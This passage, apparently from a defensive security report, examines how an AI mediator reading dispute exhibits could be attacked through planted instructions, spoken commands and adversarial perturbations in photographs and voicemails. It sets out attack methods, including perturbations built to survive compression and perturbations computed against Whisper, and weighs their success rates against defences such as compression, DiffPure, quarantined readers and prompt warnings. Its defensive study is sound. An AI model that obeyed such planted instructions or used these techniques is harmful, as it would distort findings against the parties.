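Transcription can make an audible instruction more dangerous. *Render Before Reading* gave two models the same documents with the same injected commands, once as typed text and once as synthetic speech. GPT-Audio-Mini made the attacker's tool call in 27.3% of cases with text and 1.3% with speech. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus made it in 50.5% of cases with text and 15.8% with speech. Both models could still answer most questions about the spoken documents, so the lower rates weren't simply due to a failure to process the speech. Training probably teaches models to follow typed instructions more than others, as Chen, Tsai and colleagues suggested for images.

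If the builder adds a spoken instruction to the voicemail, a recogniser would convert it into text, which models are more inclined to follow. In the experiments in *You Are the Trigger* (2026), an attacker had tampered with the recogniser so that one person's voice caused it to write a command in the transcript. All four AI agents that received such transcripts carried out harmful money transfers. A disputant normally can't tamper with the tribunal's recogniser, but the agents' behaviour matters however the command gets into the transcript.

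Misleading opinions, by contrast, may sway models more when spoken than when typed. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) measured how easily typed and spoken biased comments swayed audio models on mathematical problems. Qwen2-Audio's susceptibility score rose from 40.5 with typed comments to 79.6 with spoken ones, and GPT-4o Mini's rose from 2.2 to 14.4. These comments were part of the prompt, not of a recording submitted as evidence, so the effect on a mediator might be smaller. Still, a model that ignores a spoken command could be influenced by a confident voice in the background saying that everyone knew the pour had to go ahead.

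One advantage of a transcript is that the parties can read it. If a planted sentence appears at the top of the voicemail's transcript, the owner can ask the site manager whether he said it and then play the recording. When the model processes the audio directly, a perturbation may leave no trace except in the model's finding. But an operator who chooses transcripts loses the tone of voice, and the parties' disagreement depends on it.

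### The site manager's voicemail

Suppose the builder knows that the mediator uses an open audio model and computes a perturbation that makes the model describe the message as a clear order. The owner would have trouble proving this from the file alone. The original slab photograph is on the owner's phone, but the site manager left the voicemail on the builder's side and may have kept no copy. The owner would have to request the original message from the recipient's phone or the phone company to compare it with the exhibit.

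A short planted tone like the one in GhostPrefix would attract less attention at the start of a voicemail than in the middle of a conversation, because many messages begin with a beep. If the tribunal transcribes recordings with Whisper, whose weights are public, the builder could compute a sound specifically for it. The planted sentence would still have to go unnoticed when the owner reads the transcript, which would be difficult if the site manager remembers the call.

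A human neutral who listens to the altered voicemail should still hear "you're pouring today" with roughly the original intonation, because AudioHijack keeps speech intelligible. Listening is a good check when the tone is clear. In this case the parties disagree because the tone is unclear, and a neutral who can't tell whether the words are an order or a question may accept the AI mediator's answer.

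## Altering the image or recording before the model reads it

An operator usually can't tell which exhibits contain an instruction, so one precaution is to alter all of them. Software can compress a photograph, shrink it, blur the writing in it or redraw it, and it can simplify a recording in similar ways. Each operation discards information and stops an attack only if the attack depended on that information. A human neutral can still examine the original, but the model's findings will rest on the altered copy.

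### JPEG compression

JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from a flat tone to fine checks. It rounds the strength of each pattern to a whole number of steps. The steps are generally larger for finer patterns, and lower quality settings enlarge all the steps. A pattern weaker than half a step disappears because its strength rounds to zero.

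Suppose a hairline branch of the slab crack, one pixel wide and 16 brightness levels darker than the concrete around it, runs straight down through an otherwise even block. The strongest pattern it produces has a strength of about 23. In the standard table for quality 50, the steps for the relevant patterns run from 10 to 61, so the branch loses its sharp edges but stays visible. At quality 10 the steps are five times as large, so the smallest is 50. A pattern then needs a strength of at least 25 to survive, and the branch vanishes.

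A perturbation that randomly raises or lowers each pixel by 8 levels spreads over all 64 patterns, with a typical strength of about 8 in each. At quality 50, most of that falls below half a step, so it rounds to zero. Moderate compression can therefore remove much of a perturbation and leave the crack visible, if the attacker hasn't planned for compression.

*Seeing No Evil* (2026) shows that small changes to an image can make an adversarial perturbation much less effective if it wasn't designed to survive them. The paper's attack, a jailbreak of the open model Qwen-VL, succeeded in 92% of cases on unaltered images. The success rate fell to 6% after compression at quality 90, which few people would notice, to 9% after a slight blur, and to 10% after shrinking the image by a tenth. Faint random noise made almost no difference.

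Attackers can prepare for compression by accounting for it when they compute their changes to an image. *DRIFT* (2026) tests an attack that adds a computed patch to the images a robot's control model receives, and measures success as the proportional drop in the tasks the robot completes. Compression at quality 50 reduced the success rate to 2%, but a patch computed to account for compression raised it to 28.7%. At quality 75 and above, patches computed without accounting for compression still had success rates of 75% to 100% on two of the four sets of tasks.

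Yang and colleagues built similar preparation into CrossMPI. Their program tested each perturbation on six versions of the photograph: the plain one and five with changes in scale, rotation, brightness, blur or noise. It also penalized fine-grained changes, which compression tends to remove first. A party who tests an attack on the mediator's real system doesn't need to prepare for its compression separately, because they file only images that worked on that system.

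Blocking an attack also doesn't guarantee a correct reading. *PDA* (2026), a paper on a different defence, reports that accuracy on attacked images was 25% for one set of questions and 45% for another. JPEG compression raised these figures only to 51% and 68%.

Heavier compression makes honest exhibits harder for a model to read. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, tested nine open models on images compressed by 11 programs. Averaged over a range of file sizes, JPEG compression lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by about 335 points on a 1,000-point test of reading text, but by only 13 points on a 100-point test of general questions about photographs. The models performed worst below 0.1 bits per pixel. At that rate, the full-size slab photograph would take up 150 kilobytes, far less than a phone normally saves.

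Retraining can recover some of the loss. On a test that asks whether certain objects are in a picture, heavy JPEG compression reduced a model's score from 86.2 to 49.9, and training on compressed images raised it to 79.4. On a broader test, the score fell from 73.8 to 60.6, and retraining recovered less than a third of the difference. Zhang, Xu and colleagues use the term "information gap" for the part of the loss that no training can restore. A tribunal with an open model could retrain it on compressed exhibits, but retraining wouldn't recover details, such as a crack, that compression had removed from the file.

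Compression that people can't see may still affect a finding. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) compared JPEG quality settings of 70, 80 and 90 with the default on images with drawn markers. Model rankings on a relative-depth test shifted considerably, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro changed position. An owner who circles a crack in a photo and asks how it compares with the surrounding concrete is asking for a similarly fine judgement.

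### Shrinking and enlarging

Halving an image's width and height replaces each block of four pixels with one. Enlarging it again restores the original size but not the lost detail, because the software fills the gaps by blending neighbouring pixels. In an image of a crack, a branch one pixel wide loses about half its contrast. The main crack, three pixels wide, stays visible, but its edges soften and its width becomes harder to measure. On a diary page, the short stroke that distinguishes "not" from "now" may blur into its surroundings.

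In Repeat-After-Me, Chen, Tsai and colleagues tested this treatment and heavy JPEG compression on images with printed instructions. The table shows how often the images still triggered the attacker's exact tool call.

| Treatment | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halved, then enlarged | 4% | 25% | 57% |

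The researchers had developed the images against undefended models and did not adapt them to either treatment, so a prepared attacker would probably succeed more often. In their tests of letter size, GPT-5.5 obeyed instructions in 16-pixel letters 43% of the time and in 8-pixel letters 5% of the time. Halving an image turns 16-pixel letters into 8-pixel ones, which may explain the drop to 4%. If so, an attacker could easily offset the shrinking by using larger letters. Gemini was much less sensitive to letter size, which fits its weaker response to shrinking.

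*Counterfeit Answers* (2025), a paper on forged documents, notes that some perturbations take effect only after resizing. An operator who shrinks images for safety therefore creates another opportunity for attacks like Trail of Bits's.

### Blurring suspicious text

Compression and resizing alter the crack and the diary entry as well as the planted note. Li and colleagues designed a filter, TaCo-Guard, that alters only writing that looks like an instruction. OCR software first locates each piece of text. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, then scores each piece from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a hostile instruction, and the filter blurs every region that scores above 0.7.

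The researchers tested the filter on their printed notes, including those that denied a hazard and those that told the model not to analyse the scene.

| Model | Hazard denied, before → after | Analysis refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% → 15% | 100% → 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% → 8% | 100% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 62% → 12% | 35% → 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% → 23% | 31% → 12% |
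| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% → 4% | 15% → 0% |

With the filter, the highest remaining rate across the 12 models and six tasks was Claude Sonnet 4's 23%. In a few cases the filter barely helped. For example, Qwen3-VL-30B followed notes asking for a negative description of a person 8% of the time with or without it.

Li and colleagues expect little harm to ordinary tasks because the blurring is selective, but they warn that overly aggressive suppression "may remove useful visual information." They give no accuracy figures to show how much is lost. In the slab case, blurring a chalked note would also blur any part of the crack beneath it. The filter might also blur the site manager's order in the diary. Raising the threshold would protect the order but let more planted notes through.

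The filter also depends on OCR finding the text. DeepKeep's skewed lettering escaped OCR scanners, and a perturbation contains no text to find. A false label such as "cosmetic only" might get a low score because it isn't an instruction.

Blurring the words is less reliable than painting over them. Mistral Large 3 still followed some heavily blurred instructions, and Cisco's perturbations made some blurred text readable again. Painting a solid patch over the words leaves no letters to recover, but it also removes everything else in that area.

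Li and colleagues also tried comparing the model's internal features for the original image and the blurred copy, then moving the most suspicious features towards their values for the blurred copy. This reduced Llama 3.2 11B's rate on the navigation task from 35% to 8%, the same as the filter alone.

### Redrawing the image with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. DiffPure, a defence that researchers introduced in 2022, uses such a model to redraw an image before another model reads it. It adds random noise to bury any perturbation, then has the diffusion model remove the noise. The noisy image is:

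**x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · ε**

Here *x* is the exhibit, ε is random noise, and *t* runs from 0 to 1 as the process adds more noise. The value α(t) starts at 1, where the exhibit is unchanged, and falls towards 0, where only noise remains.

With a common schedule, α is about 0.9 when *t* is 0.1. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual in these models, the noise has a standard deviation of √0.1, or about 0.32. On a scale of 0 to 255, that is about 40 levels, enough to hide a perturbation of 8 levels. It also hides a crack that is 16 levels darker than the concrete, at least at any single pixel, though the diffusion model may still recover a long crack from the many pixels along it. Where it can't, it fills the area with whatever its training makes most likely, which could be smooth concrete.

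*AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested DiffPure on four open models against four kinds of perturbation attack. The attacks succeeded 86% to 90% of the time on average without a defence, and never with DiffPure. The attackers knew the models' weights but not the defence, so the results don't show how DiffPure would perform against an adaptive attack.

The loss of ordinary ability was very uneven. The table shows scores on clean images, without DiffPure and with it.

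| Task | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents (DocVQA) | 93.3 → 14.0 | 94.5 → 12.1 | 87.2 → 11.9 |
| Questions about charts (ChartQA) | 83.6 → 18.4 | 85.8 → 17.3 | 83.6 → 17.8 |
| Text in photographed scenes (TextVQA) | 84.0 → 40.5 | 85.1 → 39.1 | 78.0 → 37.2 |
| Counting objects (CountBench) | 82.5 → 81.3 | 85.5 → 81.5 | 69.2 → 68.8 |
| General questions (MMBench) | 85.1 → 82.7 | 87.7 → 85.3 | 88.4 → 84.6 |

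A mediator that used DiffPure on the site diary would probably lose most of what the foreman wrote, though it could still count the columns in an image of the warehouse. Some of the loss may come from shrinking the page, because many public diffusion models work on images only 256 pixels square, and most text is illegible at that size even before any noise is added.

The fourth model, LLaVA, kept 89% of its ability on average, compared with 68% to 69% for the others. LLaVA scored only 3.0 on documents before DiffPure, so it had little reading ability to lose, and its higher average doesn't mean DiffPure suits it better.

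These tests didn't cover typographic injection. The three stronger models could still answer many questions about text in scenes, so a note in large letters might well stay legible after the redrawing when the diary doesn't. The attacks based on self-interpreting images added spam or a web link to the answer but didn't slant its tone, so a slanted description of the crack is also untested.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether the user got a proper answer once DiffPure had blocked an attack. On average this happened for 76% of attacked images, more than with any other defence tested. Some of the failures would be a problem if the image were evidence. In one case the original photograph showed a baseball player, but after purification the model reported that the person was holding a yellow surfboard. DiffPure also took nearly seven times as long per image as the undefended model.

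*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes DiffCAP, a method that tries to limit the damage by adding only as much noise as an image seems to need. DiffCAP adds noise in small steps until the vector representing the image barely changes between steps, then removes the noise. The table gives the accuracy of an older model, LLaVA-1.5, under attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 4.

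| Defence | Text in scenes, clean | Text in scenes, attacked | General questions, clean | General questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| Trained JPEG layer | 34.6% | 21.1% | 68.8% | 45.8% |
| DiffPure | 20.9% | 22.2% | 67.3% | 66.0% |
| DiffCAP | 28.3% | 28.9% | 70.3% | 68.5% |

DiffCAP protected the model best against attacks, but with it the model lost nearly a quarter of its accuracy on text in clean photographs. The trained JPEG layer, which learns how strongly to compress, preserved most of that accuracy but protected the model less well.

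Text is the only kind of fine detail in these comparisons. There appear to be no published measurements of how compression or purification affects a model's judgement of cracks. The results for text may not apply to cracks, since letters are usually much darker than a faint crack but have shapes that are easier to ruin.

### A single score for protection and loss

A defence could stop every attack by erasing every image, or preserve all of a model's ability by doing nothing. Nguyen and colleagues therefore combine the two results in a defence-utility score:

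**F = 2PU / (P + U)**

*P* is the percentage of attacks stopped, and *U* is the percentage of the undefended model's utility that remains, averaged over 13 tests. The score is the harmonic mean of *P* and *U*, so it is low if either value is low. For DiffPure on Qwen2-VL, *P* is 100 and *U* is 68.5, so the score is 2 × 100 × 68.5 / 168.5, or 81.3. With no defence, *P* is about 14 and *U* is 100, so the score is about 24. AVERT's own method, which edits the model's internal values instead of the file, scored 98.7.

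The result depends heavily on which tests go into *U*. If the mediator read only scanned documents, *U* would be 15, because DiffPure cut Qwen2-VL's document score from 93.3 to 14.0. Even if DiffPure still stopped every attack, its score would be 2 × 100 × 15 / 115, or about 26, which is barely better than no defence.

The score also gives equal weight to stopping attacks and preserving utility. If one exhibit in a hundred contained a perturbation, purifying them all would protect against that one and damage the other 99. A tribunal might accept that damage to a photograph of a whole building, where fine detail matters little, but not to a diary.

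### Distorting a recording

Simple operations on sound also work by discarding detail.

| Operation | What it does | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Rounds each measurement of the sound wave to a coarser scale | Quiet speech and background sounds |
| Resampling | Stores fewer measurements per second, then restores the original rate | High frequencies, which help to distinguish "s" from "f" and one voice from another |
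| Filtering | Removes a chosen range of frequencies | Any speech or background sound in that range |
| Linear predictive coding | Rebuilds speech from a simple model of the vocal tract | Voice quality, background sound and sometimes pitch |

Filtering can remove some older types of perturbation. Chen, Wang and colleagues excluded a method that hides changes beneath louder sounds from their comparison, because earlier work had shown that simple filters easily remove those changes. AudioHijack's echo is harder to separate from the speech because it occupies much the same frequencies.

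The researchers tested all four operations as ways to detect AudioHijack. They adapted WaveGuard, a defence for speech recognisers that distorts a recording and checks how much the transcript changes. Perturbations are often fragile, so distortion should change the transcript of a tampered recording more than that of a clean one. An audio model doesn't have to produce a transcript, so the researchers compared the scores it gave to possible next tokens before and after the distortion.

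They reported the results as AUC, the area under a curve. The curve shows what share of tampered recordings a detector catches at each false-alarm rate. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen tampered recording a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

All four operations had an AUC below 0.6. Given one tampered and one clean voicemail, a detector using any of them would pick the wrong one as tampered more than 40% of the time. Hiding some of the model's audio tokens worked better, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.85.

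Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest two likely reasons why detection failed. The distortions may not remove the echo-like changes, or the model's token scores may vary too much to be a useful signal. Only the first would make the distortions useless for sanitizing recordings. The experiment is indirect evidence against sanitizing, because it measured detection and not how often the attack still worked on the distorted recordings. Echo-removal software would be a more natural countermeasure, but it wasn't among the four tested.

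Resampling would probably do little to disrupt an attack hidden in the site manager's voicemail. A traditional phone line carries almost nothing above 3,400 hertz, so reducing the recording to 8,000 measurements per second, which preserves frequencies up to 4,000 hertz, would leave it nearly unchanged. An attack designed for that recording could lie mostly in the same range.

Stronger distortion could obscure the disputed tone, though there appear to be no published measurements of how these operations affect a model's ability to tell a question from an order. The danger is clearest with linear predictive coding, which turns the message into a whisper if the software rebuilds the voice from random noise. The words "you're pouring today" may still be clear, but the whisper loses the rise or fall in pitch that would help show whether the site manager was asking.

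## Replacing the exhibit with a transcript or description

An operator can also give the AI mediator only a text version of the exhibit. A speech recogniser, an OCR program or another multimodal model converts the photograph, page or recording into text. A perturbation computed for the mediator itself then has no effect, because it was in the pixels or sound and the text doesn't preserve it. Other attacks still work after the conversion, and some become more effective.

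### Two models with different access

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the dual LLM pattern, from which this design derives. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the pattern in 2023. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted material, so that the privileged model, which has the tools, never reads it. If the quarantined model finds an e-mail address, software stores it in a variable, and the privileged model can have a message sent there without seeing the address.

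A mediator can't work under such a strict rule, since it has to know what the diary says to weigh it. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of AI agents, uses a looser version in which the privileged model reads a summary written by the quarantined one. The quarantined model may copy only plain facts, such as numbers and short identifiers, word for word. Its prompt forbids long quotations and anything that looks like a directive. On the diary page, the ban on directives should exclude a planted note to an AI reader, but like any filter for commands, it might also exclude the site manager's order.

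The looser version still limits what an attacker can do to an agent. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, concludes that an injection can't add a tool call when the plan is fixed in advance. It can still affect the result through the quarantined model's answers, which are the kind of answers a mediator's finding is based on. In one example, the injection makes that model copy notes into a reply, which the agent then sends.

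### Commands and perturbations that get through

If the builder writes an instruction in the diary's margin, an accurate transcriber will copy it, and the typed copy may be more effective than the original, as with transcribed speech. *Render Before Reading* compared text with images using fixed attack wordings. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the attacker's tool call in 98% of cases with text and 55% with images, GPT-5.4 mini in 75% and 0%, and GPT-5.5 in none with either. The paper also pooled the attacks that automated searches and human experts found on banking tasks. Against these, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 98% of cases with text and 10% with images.

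A first reader that is a language model may also follow the instructions in the note instead of copying them. It could leave the crack out of its description, and the mediator would have no way to detect the omission.

Perturbations can also corrupt the output of the model that describes an image. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, tested web agents that used shopping, classified-ad and forum sites. An open captioning model described the pictures, and GPT-4o chose what to do. The attacker could change one picture by up to 16 brightness levels.

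| Who described the picture | Descriptions carrying the attacker's message | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Open captioning model, weights known to the attacker | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-4o, weights unknown | 38% | 19% |
| Nobody; GPT-4o saw only the screen | – | 10% |

Adding a description therefore made the agent easier to attack. GPT-4o could see the screen in all three cases, so it had a chance to notice that the caption was wrong. A mediator working only from text would not have that chance. Having another model paraphrase the text reduced the attack's success rate only from 31% to 27.5%, perhaps because paraphrasing a false description does not correct it.

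These models date from 2024, and the paper's method for attacking models with unknown weights, ARE, later failed completely in the Repeat-After-Me tests. The captioner result is more worrying because it doesn't require an attack to transfer from one model to another. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) altered 7 of the 577 patches in an image and made captioning models write a caption of the attacker's choice 94% to 96% of the time. GhostPrefix did much the same to Whisper's transcripts. A small open model is therefore a risky choice for a tribunal's first reading of exhibits, even if it is cheap.

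### Forms with fixed fields

A stricter design doesn't let the first reader write sentences. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues allow it to return only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from the designer's fixed list. They also cap the number of entries so an attacker can't spell out a message in a long series of values. A form for the slab dispute might look like this.

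| Exhibit | Field | Permitted entries |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Crack visible | Yes, no, can't tell |
| Photograph | Width in millimetres | A number |
| Diary page | Date of the entry | A day, month and year |
| Diary page | Who ordered the pour | Site manager, foreman, someone else, not stated |
| Voicemail | Speaker | Site manager, someone else, can't tell |
| Voicemail | Kind of remark | Order, question, can't tell |

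This form has no place for an instruction to treat the diary as reliable, so the instruction can't reach the mediator. Jacob and colleagues tested the design on three agents. One, a shopping agent, received two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review instead of the review's text.

| Agent | Task success, without → with the design | Attack success, without → with the design |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
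| Calendar scheduling | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The zeros count only attacks that make the agent do something other than its task. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still deceive the first reader into filling in the form misleadingly. In the slab case, a note or perturbation that turns "yes" into "no" in the first row would give the builder the finding he wants, and a width of 0.2 millimetres would look as plausible as one of 2. The form also removes a warning sign. A transcript that included the planted note would show a human neutral that someone had tried to influence the model, but a wrong number would not.

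The shopping agent had some protection against false entries because it used the median score across a product's reviews, which one hostile review can barely move. A mediator may not have that protection, because the owner may have only one good photograph of the crack.

The bug-fixing agent succeeded a third less often. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the importance of ordinary written explanation in bug reports. They also had to test extensively to find suitable fields. A mediator's operator would have to choose fields before knowing which facts will decide the case. The form above has no field for recording that the crack runs out from a column, which an engineer might consider more important than its width.

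### Giving the mediator the image and its text

An operator who wants to keep the original can supply it alongside the transcript. In Repeat-After-Me, Chen, Tsai and colleagues had GPT-5-mini extract the text from each attacked document, then gave that text to the target model along with the image. In two versions of the defence, GPT-5-mini also removed anything it recognised as an injection. The table shows how often the attacker's exact tool call still went through.

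| What accompanied the image | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Filtered text | 19% | 38% | 46% |
| Filtered text and a warning | 3% | 32% | 16% |
| Unfiltered text between two warnings | 6% | 21% | 5% |

Filtering the extracted text alone failed to stop the attack in many cases, probably because the instruction was still in the picture. On GPT-5.5 and Gemini, leaving the instruction in the extracted text and labelling all of that text as untrusted worked better than filtering. This may be because the model was going to read the instruction anyway and could use the label to decide how to treat it, but the warnings were also worded differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

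As in the compression tests, the attackers had not adapted their images to the defence. The experiment also didn't test replacing the image with the text, since the target model always had both.

### Which version the model believes

Supplying two versions creates another difficulty when they disagree. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) studied how a false sentence affects a model's reading of a picture, using 499 pictures of scenes that defy common sense and 499 ordinary photographs. For each odd scene, they wrote a question whose obvious answer was wrong and added a sentence supporting that answer.

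They then tried splitting the work between two calls. A "witness" call described the picture in response to the question, and an "arbiter" call, which was not given the picture, compared the description with the sentence. The table gives accuracy on the odd scenes with the false sentence.

| Model | Picture and sentence together | Witness's description alone | Both steps, witness also saw the sentence | Both steps, sentence withheld from witness |
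|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 49.7% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.7% | 54.9% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 39.7% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7% | 35.9% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 32.5% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8% | 48.3% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.1 adopted the false claim in 92% of cases when it received the picture and the claim together, even though it was instructed to prioritize the picture. The rate fell to 8.4% when the task was split into two steps and the first reader described the picture without seeing the claim. In a dispute over a cracked slab, this is a good reason to have the first reader describe the slab before it sees the owner's letter calling the crack structural.

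The benefit depends heavily on the model being tested and on which model wrote the false sentences. Gemini 3 Flash wrote them in the main test. When GPT-4o rewrote them for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1's accuracy when given everything together rose to 68%, and three of the four models tested did better that way than with the two steps. The pictures were also artificial, and the scoring always treated the picture as correct, so Lai and Huang told the arbiter to side with a confident witness against the text. In a dispute, a party may have altered the photograph, and the same rule would then favour that party.

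Even an accurate transcript can change how much weight a document gets. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave 13 models a passage that contradicted something the model already believed, either as typed text or as a picture of the same text. They counted how often the model consistently adopted the passage's answer and compared the two forms with this measure:

**G = 100 × (I − T) / (I + T)**

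Here *I* is the rate for the picture and *T* the rate for typed text, so a positive *G* means the model follows the picture more often than the text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9 on one set of questions and 22.6 on the other, so it followed the picture about 2.5 and 1.6 times as often as the text. GPT-5.4 scored 15.3 and 3.8. The two LLaVA models followed typed text more often on both sets, while GPT-4o followed the picture more often on one set and the text more often on the other.

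This is consistent with *Render Before Reading*, because a model can be less likely to follow instructions in an image than in text but more likely to accept the image's factual claims. If that holds for exhibits, transcribing the diary could make the model more likely to follow an instruction in the margin and less likely to accept the foreman's account of the morning.

Lee and colleagues also gave the models one passage as text and another as an image, and the two supported different answers. Reversing the order changed the overall preference of 8 of the 13 models on one set of questions and 6 on the other. On the first set, GPT-5.4 treated the two about equally when the image came first (*G* = 1.8) but strongly favoured the image when it came second (63.4). When told to consider both, it strongly favoured the image in either order (71.3 and 80.5).

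The effect could be smaller or larger in mediation, because the questions concerned general knowledge and a model has no prior belief about who ordered a particular pour. The finding is still a reason to treat both parties' documents alike. If the operator transcribes the builder's diary but provides the owner's inspection report as a scan, the difference in format may favour one side.

### Errors in transcripts

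A transcript can mislead the mediator even when there is no attack. The usual measure of transcription errors is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) measured a rate of 3.5% for Whisper large-v3 on clearly read English and 34.5% on speech mixed with noise. A thirty-second voicemail contains perhaps 75 words, so these rates would mean about three errors if it was recorded in a quiet office and 26 if it was recorded beside a concrete pump.

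The number of errors in a transcript is a poor measure of how much they matter. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) found that a substantial proportion of the errors it examined in high-stakes settings changed the meaning or produced nonsense. Even the transcript with the fewest errors had two wrong place names. According to the study, people checking transcripts would probably miss such mistakes, because a wrong name can look plausible.

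Recognisers also write words when nobody is speaking. Whisper large-v3 produced words for 62% of 42 silent clips, 97% of 600 music clips and 90% of 1,168 clips of other non-speech sounds. Zolkepli explains that Whisper writes its transcript with a language model, which falls back on likely text when the audio contains little information. Newer systems also do this. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports invented text for 25% of noise-only files with Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, and 29% with Funasr-ASR.

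These tests use recordings chosen to provoke the problem, which is much rarer in ordinary speech. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection for studying a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and these were more common for speakers with longer pauses. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), the text that Whisper invents on clips without speech often consists of repeated acknowledgments or phrases typical of subtitles. In a recorded site meeting, an invented "okay" after someone proposes pouring concrete that day would look like consent.

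Training a speech recogniser to write nothing when nobody is speaking can make it miss real speech. One version of Whisper that its developers trained on noise wrote words on only 17% of Zolkepli's silent clips, but it recovered only 41% of short phrases that people might really say, compared with 70% for the original. Zolkepli did better by training on both noise and spoken versions of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The resulting model wrote words on 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 83% of the short phrases, so part of the problem is fixable.

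Speech recognisers also make more errors with some speakers than with others. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) recounts a 2020 study in which five commercial recognisers had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap remained when both groups said identical phrases. Accuracy has improved greatly since then, but the gap has not closed. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tested nine recognisers, the best of which had an overall error rate of 4.7% on a diverse set of American speakers. All nine had their highest error rate for Black speakers. For the three Whisper models, the highest error rate for any ethnic group was three to four times the lowest.

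Accent and grammar both contribute to transcription errors. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) cites work showing that Whisper is less accurate on British and Australian accents than on North American ones, and that its errors on Newcastle English follow local features of the dialect. In African American English, "they be pouring early" means that they usually pour early. A recogniser that changes "be" to "are" turns a statement about what they usually do into one about a single morning. If the parties' witnesses have different accents or dialects, transcription can put one side at a disadvantage that the mediator can't detect.

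In written exhibits, exact details such as the foreman's "now" are the easiest to lose or change. *Render Before Reading* tested AI agents on editing software after reading it as images, a task where every character counts. Even with clean print, two of the three models solved only 56% and 57% of tasks, down from 66% for both. The paper warns that misread identifiers can appear as confident wrong answers. A delivery ticket number or the time of a pour is a similar kind of detail.

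### What words leave out

A transcript with no errors still omits most of what makes an exhibit more than its words.

| Detail | What it might show in the slab dispute |
|---|---|
| Tone | Whether "you're pouring today" was an order or a question |
| Hesitation | Whether the site manager was sure of what he wanted |
| Overlapping speech | Whether someone at a site meeting objected while another person was talking |
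| Layout | Whether a line in the margin belongs to that day's entry |
| Erasures | Whether the foreman first wrote a different time for the pour |
| Signatures | Whether the person who signed the delivery ticket also signed the diary |
| Scale | Whether the crack is a hairline or wide enough to take a coin |

No one appears to have published measurements of how often these losses change a model's conclusion. The operator can reduce the losses by asking for a fuller description. The first reader could give the length of pauses in seconds, reproduce crossed-out words and note each line's position on the page. It could also give the crack's width relative to an object of known size, if the owner included one in the picture.

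Tone is harder to pass on without deciding what it means. Noting that the speaker's pitch rises on the last word lets the mediator judge whether he is asking a question, but writing that he "asks" settles this in advance. An ordinary transcript also settles it, with no sign that a choice was made, because the speech recogniser has to end "you're pouring today" with either a full stop or a question mark.

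## Warning the model and checking its answers

Compression, redrawing and transcription all change the evidence the AI mediator receives. An operator can instead give it the original exhibit and guard against hidden instructions through the prompt, the model's training or a check on its answers. The model can then detect the crack and the site manager's tone of voice as well as it ordinarily could.

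### Telling the model that exhibits are data

The easiest protection to add is a warning in the system prompt. Chen, Tsai and colleagues tried two on the images they had developed for Repeat-After-Me. One told the model to treat all text in images as data to summarise and never as commands. The other forbade any tool call that the user's current message didn't request, and described typical injected banners, including this attack's usual opening words. The table shows how often the attacker's exact tool call still went through.

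| Warning | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Treat image text as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Ignore tool requests in images | 46% | 8% | 18% |

The second warning had almost no effect on GPT-5.5, even though it nearly quoted the attack. So an operator can't assume that a warning that works on one model will work on another.

As in the compression tests, the attackers had not prepared for these defences. In the OpenClaw experiment, the attackers did prepare for a prompt with a similar warning, and they still succeeded at least 90% of the time. That attack also used a typed message, so the comparison is imperfect.

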